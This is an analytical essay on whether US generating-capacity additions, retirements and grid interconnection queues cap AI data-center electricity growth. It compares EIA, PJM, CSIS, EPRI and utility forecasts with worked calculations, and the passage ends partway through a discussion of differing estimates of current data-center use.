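# US power plant additions and grid connections as a limit on AI data-center growth

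## The argument that the grid limits AI growth

The ceiling argument is that electricity use by artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States can grow no faster than the country adds usable power supply and connects it to customers. AI systems run in data centers, which the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026) defines as facilities housing computer systems that manage and transmit data. US data centers of all kinds used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 percent of national demand, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate cited in *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* (2025), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. National consumption had hardly grown since 2007, so the power industry had been building for flat demand for many years when the AI boom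 began.

CSIS calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on expanding US computing capacity. Ostrovsky (2026) doubts this in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide from the research group Epoch AI, and says US supply will probably keep up with data centers. OpenAI funded the CSIS paper, which recommends faster permits and federal money for power supply. That is a reason to check the paper's figures, but it doesn't refute the reasoning.

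### Power, energy and the worst evening

Power is the rate at which a customer draws electricity, and energy is the total drawn over time. Engineers call the demand at a given moment "load", measure it in gigawatts (GW), and use the same word for a customer that draws it. A load of 1 GW is realistic for a data center. The Stargate campus that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). A data center with a steady load of 1 GW uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh), over the 8,760 hours in a year. This amount of energy is one average gigawatt.

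The conversion lets us compare figures in different units and catch mistakes. For example, the 176 TWh that data centers used in 2023 comes to about 20 average gigawatts. CSIS expects "over 80 GW" of new data centers by 2030 to use "over 800 TWh" a year, but 80 GW running at full power all year would use only 701 TWh.

The data center needs enough generating capacity at peak demand as well as enough energy over the year. Grids store little electricity, so power plants have to match load from moment to moment, and planners build for peak demand rather than the average. Most customers use much less power on average than at the peak. Works in Progress reports that in 2024, 42 percent of capacity in ERCOT, the grid that covers most of Texas, sat unused for half the time. A data center that draws a steady 1 GW adds 1 GW to both average and peak demand. It needs 8.76 TWh over the year and a full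 gigawatt on the worst evening, when heat has pushed up air-conditioning use, the sun has set, the wind is weak and a few large plants have broken down.

### What a power plant counts for

A plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce under rated conditions. *What is the difference between electric generation capacity and electricity generation?*, from the federal energy statistics agency EIA, defines capacity factor as the ratio of what a plant actually produces over a period to what it would produce running at that maximum throughout. Solar panels with 4 GW of capacity and a capacity factor of 25 percent would average 1 GW, which matches the data center's 8.76 TWh over a year, but they would produce almost nothing on the worst evening.

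For this reason, regional grid operators use accredited capacity, the share of nameplate capacity that they count on when the system is under the most strain. The largest operator, PJM, covers the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest. The middle column below gives ratings from PJM's *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction*, and the last column is calculated by division.

| Type of plant | Accredited share of nameplate | Nameplate that earns 1 GW of accredited capacity |
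|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 96% | 1.0 GW |
| Combined-cycle gas | 75% | 1.3 GW |
| Four-hour battery | 57% | 1.8 GW |
| Onshore wind | 37% | 2.7 GW |
| Solar that tracks the sun | 7% | 14.3 GW |

The 4 GW solar farm thus earns 0.28 GW of accredited capacity. A battery, by contrast, helps on the worst evening but generates no energy. Gas is rated well below 100 percent partly because fuel supplies have failed in winter storms. The ratings also change over time. CSIS, using earlier PJM figures, credited solar with 13 percent. Each grid operator has its own method, so PJM's percentages are only a rough guide to Texas or California.

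Planners want more capacity than the expected peak, in case demand runs high or plants fail. The reserve margin is the accredited capacity above expected peak demand, as a percentage of that demand, although PJM states its margin in installed capacity, before the accreditation discount. PJM aims for 20 percent, the level at which it expects to run short on one day in ten years. Its auction for the year starting June 2028 secured 14.7 percent, and PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) puts the shortfall at 6.8 GW of accredited capacity. PJM adds that such a shortfall reduces reserves and increases risk but doesn't necessarily lead to blackouts. The limit at peak demand is therefore somewhat flexible, because a region can take on more load than its own standard allows if it accepts lower reliability.

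### Who builds, who runs the grid, who approves

Private developers build most new plants. Works in Progress puts their share of large power projects in development at 88 percent. In parts of the country, especially the Southeast, utilities such as Georgia Power still both own plants and run the wires. In areas with a grid operator, the operator decides which plants run at each moment and studies requests to connect.

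A developer who wants to connect a plant joins the generator queue, the list of proposed plants and batteries awaiting permission. The grid operator models the system at peak demand with the plant added, works out which lines or substations would overload, and quotes the developer a price for the upgrades. If the developer accepts, a further study settles the physical connection. Once the studies are complete and someone has agreed to cover the upgrade costs, the two sides sign an interconnection agreement, the contract that lets the plant connect. The data center waits in a separate large-load queue for permission to draw power. Because a place in one queue doesn't advance a project in the other, the 1 GW data center can have its grid connection approved and still lack a plant to supply it, or the reverse.

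The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while states control retail service and decide where plants may go. The law firm Pillsbury notes that states have traditionally overseen even very large customers, such as steel mills and data centers, as retail load. FERC is now testing that division. In June 2026, it ordered all six grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads. On 9 October, it rejected most of PJM's plan to curtail data centers that lacked matching new generation, in part because the plan intruded on state jurisdiction, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*. On 16 November, PJM proposed studying large loads and new generators in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely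 watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*.

A data center can also ask for less than full grid service. Firm service is grid supply assured at all hours; under non-firm service, the operator may cut the customer off when the grid is short of power. Perkins Coie's *FERC Orders PJM To Revise Tariff To Accommodate Co-Located Load Arrangement* (2026) describes a case that fits the running example, in which a 1,000 MW load beside 900 MW of generation buys only 100 MW of firm service. PJM plans transmission and capacity for only that 100 MW. On-site generation means power plants at the data center, on the customer's side of the meter. An islanded site has no grid connection.

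### The five premises

With these terms the ceiling argument breaks into five premises.

1. **AI load needs supply that is there at all hours.** Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working together, often for weeks, and the owner of a 1 GW cluster loses the use of very expensive hardware whenever it stops. The premise weakens if data centers can cut their draw in the few worst hours of the year. Ostrovsky cites an estimate that giving up 0.25 percent of annual consumption, equal to about 22 hours of full shutdown, would free 76 GW on the existing grid, but adds that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy.

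2. **Usable supply grows by a known amount each year.** Plants take long enough to build that the next year's additions are mostly visible in advance. The word "usable" matters a great deal here. Developers installed a record 30 GW of solar in 2024, which at PJM's newest rating counts for about 2 GW. CSIS applied the older PJM ratings to the whole country and found that accredited capacity had stagnated since 2010 and may have fallen, even though nameplate capacity rose by 172 GW. It concedes that the method is rough.

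3. **That amount cannot be raised quickly.** CSIS reported in 2025 that makers of gas turbines had order books stretching past 2028, so that a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030. The same paper also holds evidence on the other side: the industry built over 220 GW in the five years from 2001 to 2005.

4. **Projected AI load exceeds what is left after other needs.** The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, forecasts that summer peak demand will rise by 224 GW in ten years, mostly because of data centers, as Utility Dive reported. Other claimants include electric vehicles, heating and factories, and plants that retire need replacing first. Rob Gramlich of the consultancy Grid Strategies told Fortune (2026) that data centers account for only about half of demand growth. Gramlich's colleagues Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026),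 in *Review of NERC's 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, think NERC may overstate the danger, partly because load forecasts can run high.

5. **There is no large way round the grid.** The research firm SemiAnalysis forecasts more than 40 GW of data centers with their own power, according to CSIS's *Large Load Reform*. If that is right, the premise is in trouble, though an on-site gas plant still needs a turbine from the same manufacturers.

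Under the first four premises, a region's room for new AI load is the accredited capacity it adds in a year, minus retirements and growth in other peak demand. A region that adds 20 GW, retires 5 GW, and sees other peak demand grow by 5 GW has room for 10 GW of new AI load. CSIS insists that the matching capacity must be in the same planning region as the data center, so a surplus in Texas does not help Virginia, and a national surplus can hide a local shortage. The calculation also assumes that existing plants have no spare capacity. CSIS asserts this outright (there is "effectively no 'spare capacity'" nationally), but it is a sixth premise, and a contestable one given how much capacity sits idle outside peak hours.

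### What "ceiling" can mean

CSIS does not believe that US power supply has a physical ceiling, an amount the country could not exceed with any amount of money or time. It writes that the engineering challenges of meeting AI's demand "are not difficult".

The limit could instead be a price at which projects stop, but the figures favor those who doubt this. At 16 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average US residential rate that Works in Progress gives, the 1 GW data center would pay about $1.4 billion a year for power. Stargate's Abilene campus will cost well over $40 billion for its 1.2 GW, or more than $33 billion per gigawatt. Doubling the price of power would add roughly 4 percent of the construction cost each year, which would be unlikely to stop a project that expects to earn back its other costs. Ostrovsky similarly argues that operators who can pay for chips can probably pay for power.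 CSIS largely agrees about price, noting that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rented gas generators in Memphis at far higher unit costs than a large grid-connected plant because the grid was too slow.

The strong form of the argument is mostly about delay, where the supply does come, but later than the developer wants it. CSIS's main evidence is waiting time, which can be up to seven years for a data center in Northern Virginia. CSIS's *The Rise of "Watt's Law"* (Maryam Cope, February 2026) similarly claims that power supply, not silicon, sets the upper bound on "how quickly new AI compute can be deployed". A long enough delay can still stop a project, since a firm facing a seven-year wait may build elsewhere or not at all.

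A cap on yearly growth delays AI load without limiting its final level, and the delays lengthen the more load developers want to add. Suppose AI load starts at 20 GW and the grid can take on 10 GW more each year, while developers want to double their load annually, roughly the pace Ostrovsky reports for data center power requirements.

| AI load | Year developers want it | Year the grid can supply it | Delay |
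|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GW | 1 | 2 | 1 year |
| 80 GW | 2 | 6 | 4 years |
| 160 GW | 3 | 14 | 11 years |

The grid eventually reaches every level in the table, but the delay depends heavily on whether yearly additions stay at 10 GW. If they grew by 30 percent a year, to 13 GW in the second year and about 17 GW in the third, the grid would reach 160 GW in year 7 instead of year 14.

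## How much generating capacity the United States adds each year

Power companies added 53 GW of capacity to the US grid in 2025, the most since 2002, according to EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). As of February 2026, they planned to add 86 GW that year, which would be a record. The planned additions include 43.4 GW of solar, 24 GW of batteries, 11.8 GW of wind and 6.3 GW of gas.

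Both totals are nameplate capacity, before subtracting plants that close. They are much larger than the 10 GW a year assumed in the delay table above, but after allowing for delays, accreditation and closures, the 2026 additions are probably worth between 10 and 18 GW at peak demand.

### Planned and actual additions

The plans come from EIA's *Preliminary Monthly Electric Generator Inventory* (2026), which draws on a survey of existing and proposed plants of at least 1 megawatt (MW). Developers report their own opening dates, so the total is not adjusted for delays, and it has exceeded the capacity actually added in both of the last two years.

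The United States added 51.2 GW of generating capacity in 2024, according to EIA's *Table 4.6. Utility-Scale Capacity Additions, Retirements and Changes by Energy Source, 2024*, and 53 GW in 2025. In both years, a little over 80 percent of the planned capacity opened on time. By the middle of 2024, developers had opened 20.2 GW and expected to open another 42.6 GW by December, for a total of 62.8 GW, according to EIA's *U.S. power grid added 20.2 GW of generating capacity* (2024). For 2025, Renewables Now reported an early plan of 63 GW, which had risen to 64 GW by August, according to EIA's *U.S. developers report half of new electric generating capacity will come from* (2025).

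Annual additions fall short of plans partly because many developers aim to finish by the end of December, so a delay of a few weeks moves a plant into the next year. The monthly figures in EIA's *Table 4.08.B. Capacity Factors for Utility Scale Generators Primarily Using Non-Fossil Fuels* imply that about 6 GW of solar, a fifth of the year's total, started up in December 2024. Late plants reappear in the next year's plan, so some of the 86 GW planned for 2026 was originally scheduled for 2025. Two offshore wind farms, Vineyard Wind 1 and Revolution Wind, are in the 2026 plan because of earlier delays.

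Politics may also have contributed to the shortfall in 2025, but ordinary delays in permits, equipment and grid connections probably explain more of it. Solar additions came to 27.2 GW against an expected 32.5 GW, and PV Tech's *EIA* (2026) links the slowdown to the second Trump administration's uncertain or hostile policy on renewable energy. But batteries fell short by a similar proportion, even though federal policy was much more favorable to them than to solar. Solar and batteries together made up 81 percent of the 63 GW plan, so about 18.5 GW of batteries were planned, and 15 GW opened.

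Additions in 2026 are also running behind plan. Synapse Energy Economics (2026) counted 8 GW of new renewables and storage through March. The American Clean Power Association (ACP), an industry group, counted another 17.1 GW from April to June, according to PV Tech's *US adds 17.1GW of clean power capacity in record Q2, ACP reports*. That makes about 25 GW in six months, out of 79 GW planned for the year. In 2024 and 2025, roughly 40 percent of each year's additions came in the first half. If 2026 follows that pattern, it will end with about 60 GW of solar, wind and batteries, or perhaps 65 GW including gas.

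Solar is the furthest behind its full-year plan, which is 60 percent larger than what opened in 2025. ACP's figures imply that about 11 GW opened in the first half, slightly less than the 12 GW that EIA counted in the first half of 2025. Wind did well only because of one project, SunZia in New Mexico, which supplied 3.65 GW of the nearly 5 GW of wind that opened in the second quarter. SunZia had been in development for about a decade (Climate Solutions News, 2026), so it is weak evidence of what developers are starting now.

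Operators added 8.3 GW of battery storage in the first half of 2026 and planned another 14 GW for the second half, according to EIA's *Battery storage capacity averaged 70% growth over the last three years* (2026). Total battery capacity had reached 55.7 GW by the end of September, up 18.2 GW in twelve months, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA* (2026). These figures imply that operators added about 4 GW in the third quarter. To meet the plan, they would have to add about 10 GW between October and December, more than they added in the whole first half.

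### Why industry counts differ from EIA's

These figures differ from those in some press reports, sometimes by a lot. For the second quarter of 2026, ACP counted 7.4 GW of new utility-scale solar. The Solar Energy Industries Association (SEIA) counted 9.6 GW, according to PV Tech's *Safe harbour surge sees US add 11.4GW new solar PV* (2026). Most of the gap arises because SEIA measures the direct current that the panels can produce, while ACP and EIA measure the alternating current that reaches the grid after passing through an inverter. Developers usually install about 1.3 times as much panel capacity as the inverters can pass, because panels rarely reach full output. The ratio of 9.6 to 7.4 is also about 1.3.

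The sources also count different systems. SEIA's headline figure of 11.4 GW includes almost 1.9 GW of home, business and community solar, while EIA's survey leaves out systems under 1 MW. Press reports often draw on the SUN DAY Campaign, a group that promotes renewable energy and reworks EIA's data. Its most recent total, reported in UA.News' *US renewables and storage added 20 times more capacity*, is 62.3 GW of renewables and large batteries in the year to 30 September 2026. That is close to the pace estimated above, although it may include small rooftop systems.

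Even EIA publishes more than one figure for the same year. It first reported 48.6 GW for 2024 and later raised the total to 51.2 GW as late paperwork came in. Its February figure for solar in 2025 was 27.2 GW, while National Law Review cites later EIA data that put it at 29 GW. EIA also publishes "net summer capacity", which is what a plant can deliver in hot weather. This is almost the same as nameplate capacity for solar but lower for gas, because turbines produce less in hot, thin air. The gas plants that opened in 2024 had 2.5 GW of nameplate capacity but only 2.1 GW of summer capacity.

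### What the 2026 plan is worth

We estimate yearly energy by multiplying each plant type's nameplate capacity by its capacity factor. In 2025, capacity factors averaged 24.0 percent for solar and 33.8 percent for wind, according to EIA. The planned 43.4 GW of solar would therefore average 10.4 GW of output, or about 91 TWh a year. The gas figures below, 59.7 percent for combined-cycle plants and 14.7 percent for simple turbines, are for 2024 and come from *US Electricity*, a discussion-board post. That is a weak source, but so little of the planned capacity is gas that an error of ten percentage points would change the total average output by well under 1 GW. The right-hand columns use the PJM ratings given earlier and treat all gas as combined-cycle, which probably overstates the rating of the simple turbines.

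| Type | Planned for 2026 (GW) | Capacity factor | Average GW | PJM accredited share | Accredited GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 43.4 | 24.0% | 10.4 | 7% | 3.0 |
| Batteries | 24.0 | none | 0 | 57% | 13.7 |
| Wind | 11.8 | 33.8% | 4.0 | 37% | 4.4 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 3.3 | 59.7% | 2.0 | 75% | 2.5 |
| Other gas | 3.0 | 14.7% | 0.4 | 75% | 2.2 |
| Total | about 86 | | 16.8 | | 25.8 |

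The 86 GW plan is thus worth about 17 GW as year-round energy and about 26 GW at the peak.

We can check the energy method against 2025 data. On average, the country had 32.2 GW more solar and 6.0 GW more wind capacity in service in 2025 than in 2024. Multiplying each year's average capacity by that year's capacity factor gives an increase of 9.8 average gigawatts, or 86 TWh. Renewables Now reported that wind and solar generation actually rose by 88 TWh.

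A solar plant averages 24 percent of its capacity because of night and clouds, which its owner can't change, while a simple gas turbine averages 15 percent because its owner saves it for hours when electricity prices are high. If all 6.3 GW of new gas ran at 85 percent, it would supply an average of 5.4 GW instead of 2.4 GW. The 17 GW estimate of the new plants' output assumes that operators run them as they run similar plants now, and the country could get more energy from them if it needed to.

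#### Batteries

Batteries slightly reduce the total electricity supplied over a year, because they store power from other plants and typically lose 10 to 20 percent of it in charging and discharging. But they allow electricity to be used later than it is generated. By ACP's count, the batteries that opened in the second quarter of 2026 had 4.7 GW of power and 17.2 gigawatt-hours of storage, so they can run at full output for about 3.7 hours. A 1 GW battery of this kind can charge at midday, when solar power is plentiful and cheap, and deliver 1 GW from about six in the evening until nearly ten, which lets it substitute for a power plant if the grid is short of power in those hours.

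A four-hour battery can't sustain its full output through a cold spell when the grid is short of power all night and has little surplus for recharging, so PJM counts only 57 percent of its nameplate capacity. Even so, batteries supply more than half of the plan's accredited capacity, though none of its energy. Solar supplies 62 percent of the energy and 12 percent of the accredited capacity.

#### Why solar's value at the peak falls

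On a hypothetical grid, demand reaches 100 GW at 5 p.m. and is still 92 GW at 8 p.m., after sunset. The grid's solar panels produce half their nameplate capacity at 5 p.m. and nothing at 8 p.m.

The first 10 GW of solar produces 5 GW at five o'clock, so the other plants have to cover 95 GW instead of 100. Because it replaces 5 GW of other capacity, this solar should be rated at 50 percent. Another 10 GW lowers the five o'clock requirement to 90 GW, but the other plants still have to cover 92 GW at eight, so the new panels replace only 3 GW and should be rated at 30 percent. Any solar added after that should be rated at zero, because the other plants now have to cover the most at eight, when it is dark.

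PJM's 7 percent also reflects the seasons. PJM expects most of its shortages in winter, when demand peaks in the early morning and evening. The national solar fleet ran at 31.9 percent of capacity in June 2025 and 13.1 percent in December, according to EIA.

In the example, 20 GW of solar has cut the need for other plants by 8 GW, though another panel would not cut it further. PJM's ratings measure what the next plant would contribute, so they suit calculations about new additions but undervalue the solar already on the grid. CSIS applied these ratings to the whole national fleet when it concluded that accredited capacity had stagnated since 2010, so it probably underestimated the growth.

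Each additional battery also becomes less valuable as more are added. The first few reduce a short, sharp peak in demand, but the remaining peak is lower and longer, and four hours of storage no longer covers it. Solar slows this decline because it meets afternoon demand, leaving a shorter evening peak for the batteries. Developers increasingly build solar and batteries together, according to EIA's *The share of solar generation with co-located battery storage is increasing* (2026).

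PJM's ratings are an especially rough guide to this plan because so little of it is in PJM's territory. Texas alone has 40 percent of the planned solar and 53 percent of the planned batteries. With the older 13 percent solar rating that CSIS used, the total would rise from 26 to about 28 GW. Each change of ten percentage points in the battery rating would move the total by 2.4 GW.

### Retirements

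Owners planned to retire nearly 11 GW of capacity in 2026, including 6.4 GW of coal and 4.6 GW of gas, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). If those plants are accredited at about 75 percent of their capacity, like combined-cycle gas, retiring them would remove about 8 GW of accredited capacity, almost a third of the accredited capacity that all 86 GW of planned additions would provide.

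Plant retirements also fall behind schedule, and recently by more than construction. Owners planned to retire 12.3 GW in 2025 but retired only 4.6 GW, the least since 2008. Coal accounted for most of the difference, with 2.6 GW retired of the 8.5 GW scheduled, according to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026).

Some of these plants stayed open because the Department of Energy used emergency powers under the Federal Power Act to keep 3.2 GW at five coal plants available, including the 1.3 GW J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and the department can renew it. The owners of Brandon Shores in Maryland, South Oak Creek in Wisconsin and Comanche in Colorado made their own decisions to postpone closing a combined 2.2 GW. The difference matters for forecasts because a court or a new administration could end the emergency orders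 within months, while an owner who expects high power prices has a lasting reason to keep a plant running.

Coal closures seem to have fallen behind schedule again in 2026. US coal capacity fell by 2.7 GW in the year to 31 August, according to UA.News' *US renewables could overtake gas in installed capacity in 2027*. Closures at the Intermountain plant in Utah in October and November 2025 account for 1.8 GW of that. This leaves less than 1 GW for the first eight months of 2026, against 6.4 GW planned for the year.

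Keeping an old plant open is one of the fastest ways to have more capacity at peak demand. In 2025, owners retired 7.7 GW less capacity than planned. At a 75 percent rating, the plants that stayed open provide 5.8 GW of accredited capacity, nearly twice that of all the solar planned for 2026. But a plant kept open adds no further capacity the following year, and it becomes less reliable as it ages.

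Suppose 60 to 70 GW of new capacity opens in 2026, with the shortfall spread evenly across types. The additions would then provide 18 to 21 GW of accredited capacity. Retirements would subtract 3.5 GW if they match the 2025 level, or about 8 GW if owners carry out the full plan, leaving a net gain of 10 to 18 GW.

That would still be a large improvement on 2024, when accredited additions were about 13 GW and retirements about 8 GW by the same ratings, for a net gain of about 5 GW. Gas capacity shrank that year, with 2.5 GW opening and 5.2 GW closing. Batteries account for most of the improvement since then.

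### The July 2026 tax-credit deadline

The budget law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 ended federal tax credits for new wind and solar projects, with two exceptions. Developers who started construction within a year of the signing could still claim the credit and generally had about four years to finish. Those who started later could claim it only if they finished by the end of 2027.

PV Tech reports that the deadline set off a rush both to finish projects and to start them, and attributes the 61 percent rise in SEIA's count of utility-scale solar in the second quarter of 2026 to the deadline. Completions seem only loosely connected to it, because a solar farm that opened in May 2026 had started construction long before the deadline, and its owner would still have received the credit if it had opened in November.

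The effect should appear mainly in construction starts. ACP counted 130 projects, totaling nearly 14 GW, that started construction in the second quarter, and a little over half of them were solar. That is less than the 17.1 GW that opened in the same period, so there is little sign of a rush to start building. However, a developer could qualify with a limited amount of early physical work, which ACP may not count as a start.

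Projects that qualify for the tax credits should sustain additions for several years. PV Tech reports that Wood Mackenzie, the consultancy that co-writes SEIA's reports, expects about 44 GW (direct current) of new solar a year through 2031. The consultancy names permitting and the end of the credits as the main risks. If the forecast includes rooftop systems, as SEIA's totals do, the utility-scale share would be roughly 37 GW of direct current, or 28 GW as EIA counts it.

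Wood Mackenzie's solar forecast is close to what the country built in 2024 and 2025, but about 16 GW below what developers plan to build. The plans they have reported to EIA show 44.5 GW of utility-scale solar in the year to September 2027, according to UA.News. Such plans often slip, so Wood Mackenzie's forecast looks like the better guide. The additional 16 GW would generate an average of roughly 4 GW but add only about 1 GW of accredited capacity. A solar slump after the deadline would therefore reduce total energy supply much more than supply at peak demand.

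Batteries matter far more for capacity at the peak, and the 2025 law left most battery credits in place into the 2030s. Operators plan to add 26 GW of batteries in 2027 and 14 GW in 2028, according to EIA, although the drop may only mean that many developers haven't reported their 2028 projects yet. SEIA and the research firm Benchmark Mineral Intelligence forecast 708 gigawatt-hours of storage by 2030, up from just over 200 in late 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *SEIA* (2026). That would require adding about 120 gigawatt-hours a year, or around 33 GW of batteries like those now opening. The industry installed 48 gigawatt-hours in the first nine months of 2026, and third-quarter installations were slightly lower than a year earlier, so the forecast depends on growth picking up again.

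FERC expects 123.6 GW of new renewable capacity by August 2029, about 41 GW a year, but a net gain of only 11.6 GW from fossil and nuclear plants over the whole period, as UA.News also reports.

### The gas boom of 2002

The country has added usable capacity much faster than this before. In 2002 developers opened 58 GW, of which 57 GW ran on natural gas, according to EIA. The table below applies today's ratings and capacity factors to that year's additions. The energy column is calculated as if the 2002 plants ran as often as modern combined-cycle plants, though many ran less often.

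| Year | Nameplate added (GW) | Average GW | Accredited GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 58 | up to 34 | 43 |
| 2024 | 51 | 12 | 13 |
| 2026, if the whole plan opens | 86 | 17 | 26 |
| 2026, if 65 GW opens | 65 | 13 | 20 |

By nameplate capacity, 2026 is likely to set a record. By accredited capacity, it will probably reach less than half of the 2002 level.

The 2002 figure is evidence that American builders and engineers can increase yearly additions quickly, but it is weaker evidence about the next few years. The boom depended on a supply of gas turbines that manufacturers can't match today, when they already have orders for years ahead. Developers also built far ahead of demand, power prices fell, and large owners of gas plants such as NRG Energy and Mirant filed for bankruptcy in 2003. Lenders and turbine makers who remember that have a reason to wait for firm contracts before they finance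 another boom.

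## How much new load data centers are expected to bring

In most forecasts, US data centers add 5 to 14 average gigawatts of electricity use a year through 2030. Requests to connect are far larger. In Texas alone, developers were seeking to connect 474 GW of large loads in June 2026, more than half of US peak demand. Much of the gap arises because a request to connect, a contract, a site's maximum draw and its measured consumption are different quantities. Press reports often treat them as the same.

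### One project, four numbers

Suppose a developer wants to build one 1 GW campus but doesn't know which utility can connect it soonest. The developer applies to three utilities, adding 1 GW to each one's large-load queue, and signs a 1 GW contract with one that makes a good offer. The contract covers the hottest possible day with every machine busy, plus some room to expand, so the campus never draws more than 0.8 GW even when it is full of chips. Over a year it averages 80 percent of that maximum, or 0.64 GW.

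| Quantity | Figure for the campus |
|---|---|
| Requests to connect | 3.0 GW |
| Contracted capacity | 1.0 GW |
| Maximum draw | 0.8 GW |
| Measured consumption | 0.64 average GW (5.6 TWh a year) |

The campus also takes years to fill. With one of its four buildings open, it would draw at most about 0.2 GW, even though its contract would still be for 1 GW.

A data center's load factor is its average power draw divided by its maximum, and 80 percent is realistic. *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running* (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, Grid Strategies, 2025) reports that the utility Dominion measured 82 percent for large data centers in Virginia in 2024 and that Duke Energy plans for 80 percent. Even a busy site doesn't always draw its maximum, because training runs stop and start. The draw of one 450 MW data center fell to 7 MW within 36 seconds.

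ERCOT's records also show large loads using less power than they have permission to draw. By March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW of large loads to start drawing power, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026). As of April, the sites' individual record peaks totaled 5.9 GW, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Their individual peaks within a single month totaled 3.9 GW, and the most they drew together at any moment that month was 3.8 GW. ERCOT labels the monthly readings "March 2025" in a presentation from March 2026. If that isn't a typo, the readings are a year older than the approvals, and part of the gap is growth since then.

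Contracts are a better guide to new load than requests because breaking them costs money. Ohio regulators approved a tariff in July 2025 that requires new data centers above 25 MW to pay the utility AEP Ohio for at least 85 percent of their subscribed capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less, according to an article by the energy supplier Shipley Energy on Boston 25 News. Under those terms the campus above would pay for 0.85 GW while averaging 0.64 GW, which would give its developer a good reason to contract for less.

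### The national forecasts

The most widely quoted forecast is that US summer peak demand will grow by 166 GW between 2025 and 2030, with about 90 GW of that coming from data centers. Wilson and colleagues added up the forecasts that utilities and grid operators file with FERC, plus a recent update from SPP, the grid operator for the central plains. The same exercise gave five-year growth of 24 GW in 2022, 38 GW in 2023 and 64 GW in 2024. The rise to 166 GW was less sudden than it looks, because planners' later updates had already raised the 2024 figure to about 127 GW. In August 2026, Grid Strategies' *Load Growth Forecast Reports* page still listed the November 2025 edition as the latest.

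Four grid operators account for almost three quarters of the 166 GW: ERCOT in Texas with 53 GW, PJM with 30, SPP with 24 and MISO, which covers much of the Midwest, with 16. An error in the Texas forecast alone could therefore change the national total substantially.

The 90 GW for data centers is partly a judgment call, since many utilities don't say which customers they expect to drive growth. No public utility forecast separates AI from other data centers. Of the remaining growth, Wilson and colleagues attribute about 30 GW to factories, 10 GW to oil, gas and mining, and 30 GW to everything else, including electric vehicles and heating.

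Other forecasters use different evidence. The investment bank TD Cowen worked from expected shipments of data center chips, and the research firm Cleanview tracks individual projects. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the utility industry, combines state-level data on operating sites, construction in progress and announced plans. From these data, its report *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) projects that data centers will use 9 to 17 percent of US electricity by 2030, up from 4 to 5 percent today. That range is 60 percent higher than EPRI's previous one. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had earlier projected 6.7 to 12 percent by 2028.

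The last column below converts each forecast into average gigawatts added per year. For forecasts of peak draw, the conversion assumes an 80 percent load factor. For EPRI's forecast, it assumes that data centers now use 4.5 percent of total electricity consumption and that all other consumption stays flat.

| Forecast | Date | What it counts | Result | Average GW added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
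| Utility filings (Wilson and colleagues, Grid Strategies) | November 2025 | Peak growth, 2025–2030 | 90 GW | 14 |
| TD Cowen | May 2024 | New demand by 2030, from chip shipments | 65 GW | 10 |
| Cleanview | October 2025 | Projects scheduled by 2029 | 60 GW | 10–12 |
| Wilson and colleagues (EPRI) | 2026 | Share of US electricity in 2030 | 9–17% | 5–14 |

The utilities' figure matches the top of EPRI's range, and the estimates based on chip and project counts fall within that range. Several of these forecasters draw on the same announcements, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The chip-based estimate is the most independent check, because a data center without chips draws almost no power, but that estimate, from TD Cowen, is more than two years old.

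#### What EIA expects to measure

EIA forecasts total electricity consumption rather than data center load, and only a year or so ahead. Its November 2026 outlook forecasts US consumption of 4,306 TWh in 2026 and 4,370 TWh in 2027, up from 4,216 TWh in 2025, according to the broadcaster CNA. Average demand from all uses combined would therefore grow by about 10 gigawatts in 2026 and 7 in 2027.

The commercial sector, which includes most data centers, accounts for a little over half of the 2026 growth. EIA expects commercial sales to rise from 1,503 to 1,557 TWh, an increase of 6 gigawatts in average demand. If data centers caused all of that increase, their growth would be near the bottom of EPRI's range. They could be growing somewhat faster, since offices and shops may be using less, and sales figures leave out power that a data center generates for itself. In its October outlook, EIA expected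 commercial growth to slow from 3.7 percent in 2026 to 2.8 percent in 2027, according to Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026).

Small differences between EIA's outlooks mean little. In October the agency put 2025 electricity consumption at 4,195 TWh, according to Fakti.bg's *Record electricity consumption expected due to artificial intelligence*. A month later it raised its estimate to 4,216 TWh. The increase equals an average of 2.4 gigawatts, a third of the growth that EIA now expects in 2027.

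The utilities' filings are much harder to reconcile with this outlook. They project that electricity use will rise by 1,394 TWh between 2025 and 2030, or about 32 average gigawatts a year. If EIA is right about 2026 and 2027, consumption would have to grow by 47 average gigawatts a year from 2028 to 2030 to reach the utilities' projection, more than four times the growth EIA expects in 2026. The consultancy ICF expects a slower rise of 39 percent by 2035, or around 19 average gigawatts a year counted from 2025 (Howland, 2026, *445 GW — mainly solar, storage — to come online by 2030*).

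#### Disagreement about current use

Forecasters also disagree about how much electricity data centers use now. EPRI's estimate of 4 to 5 percent of US electricity use is about 170 to 210 TWh. S&P Global Energy's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts 2025 use at 366 TWh, nearly twice as much, and forecasts 728 TWh by 2030.

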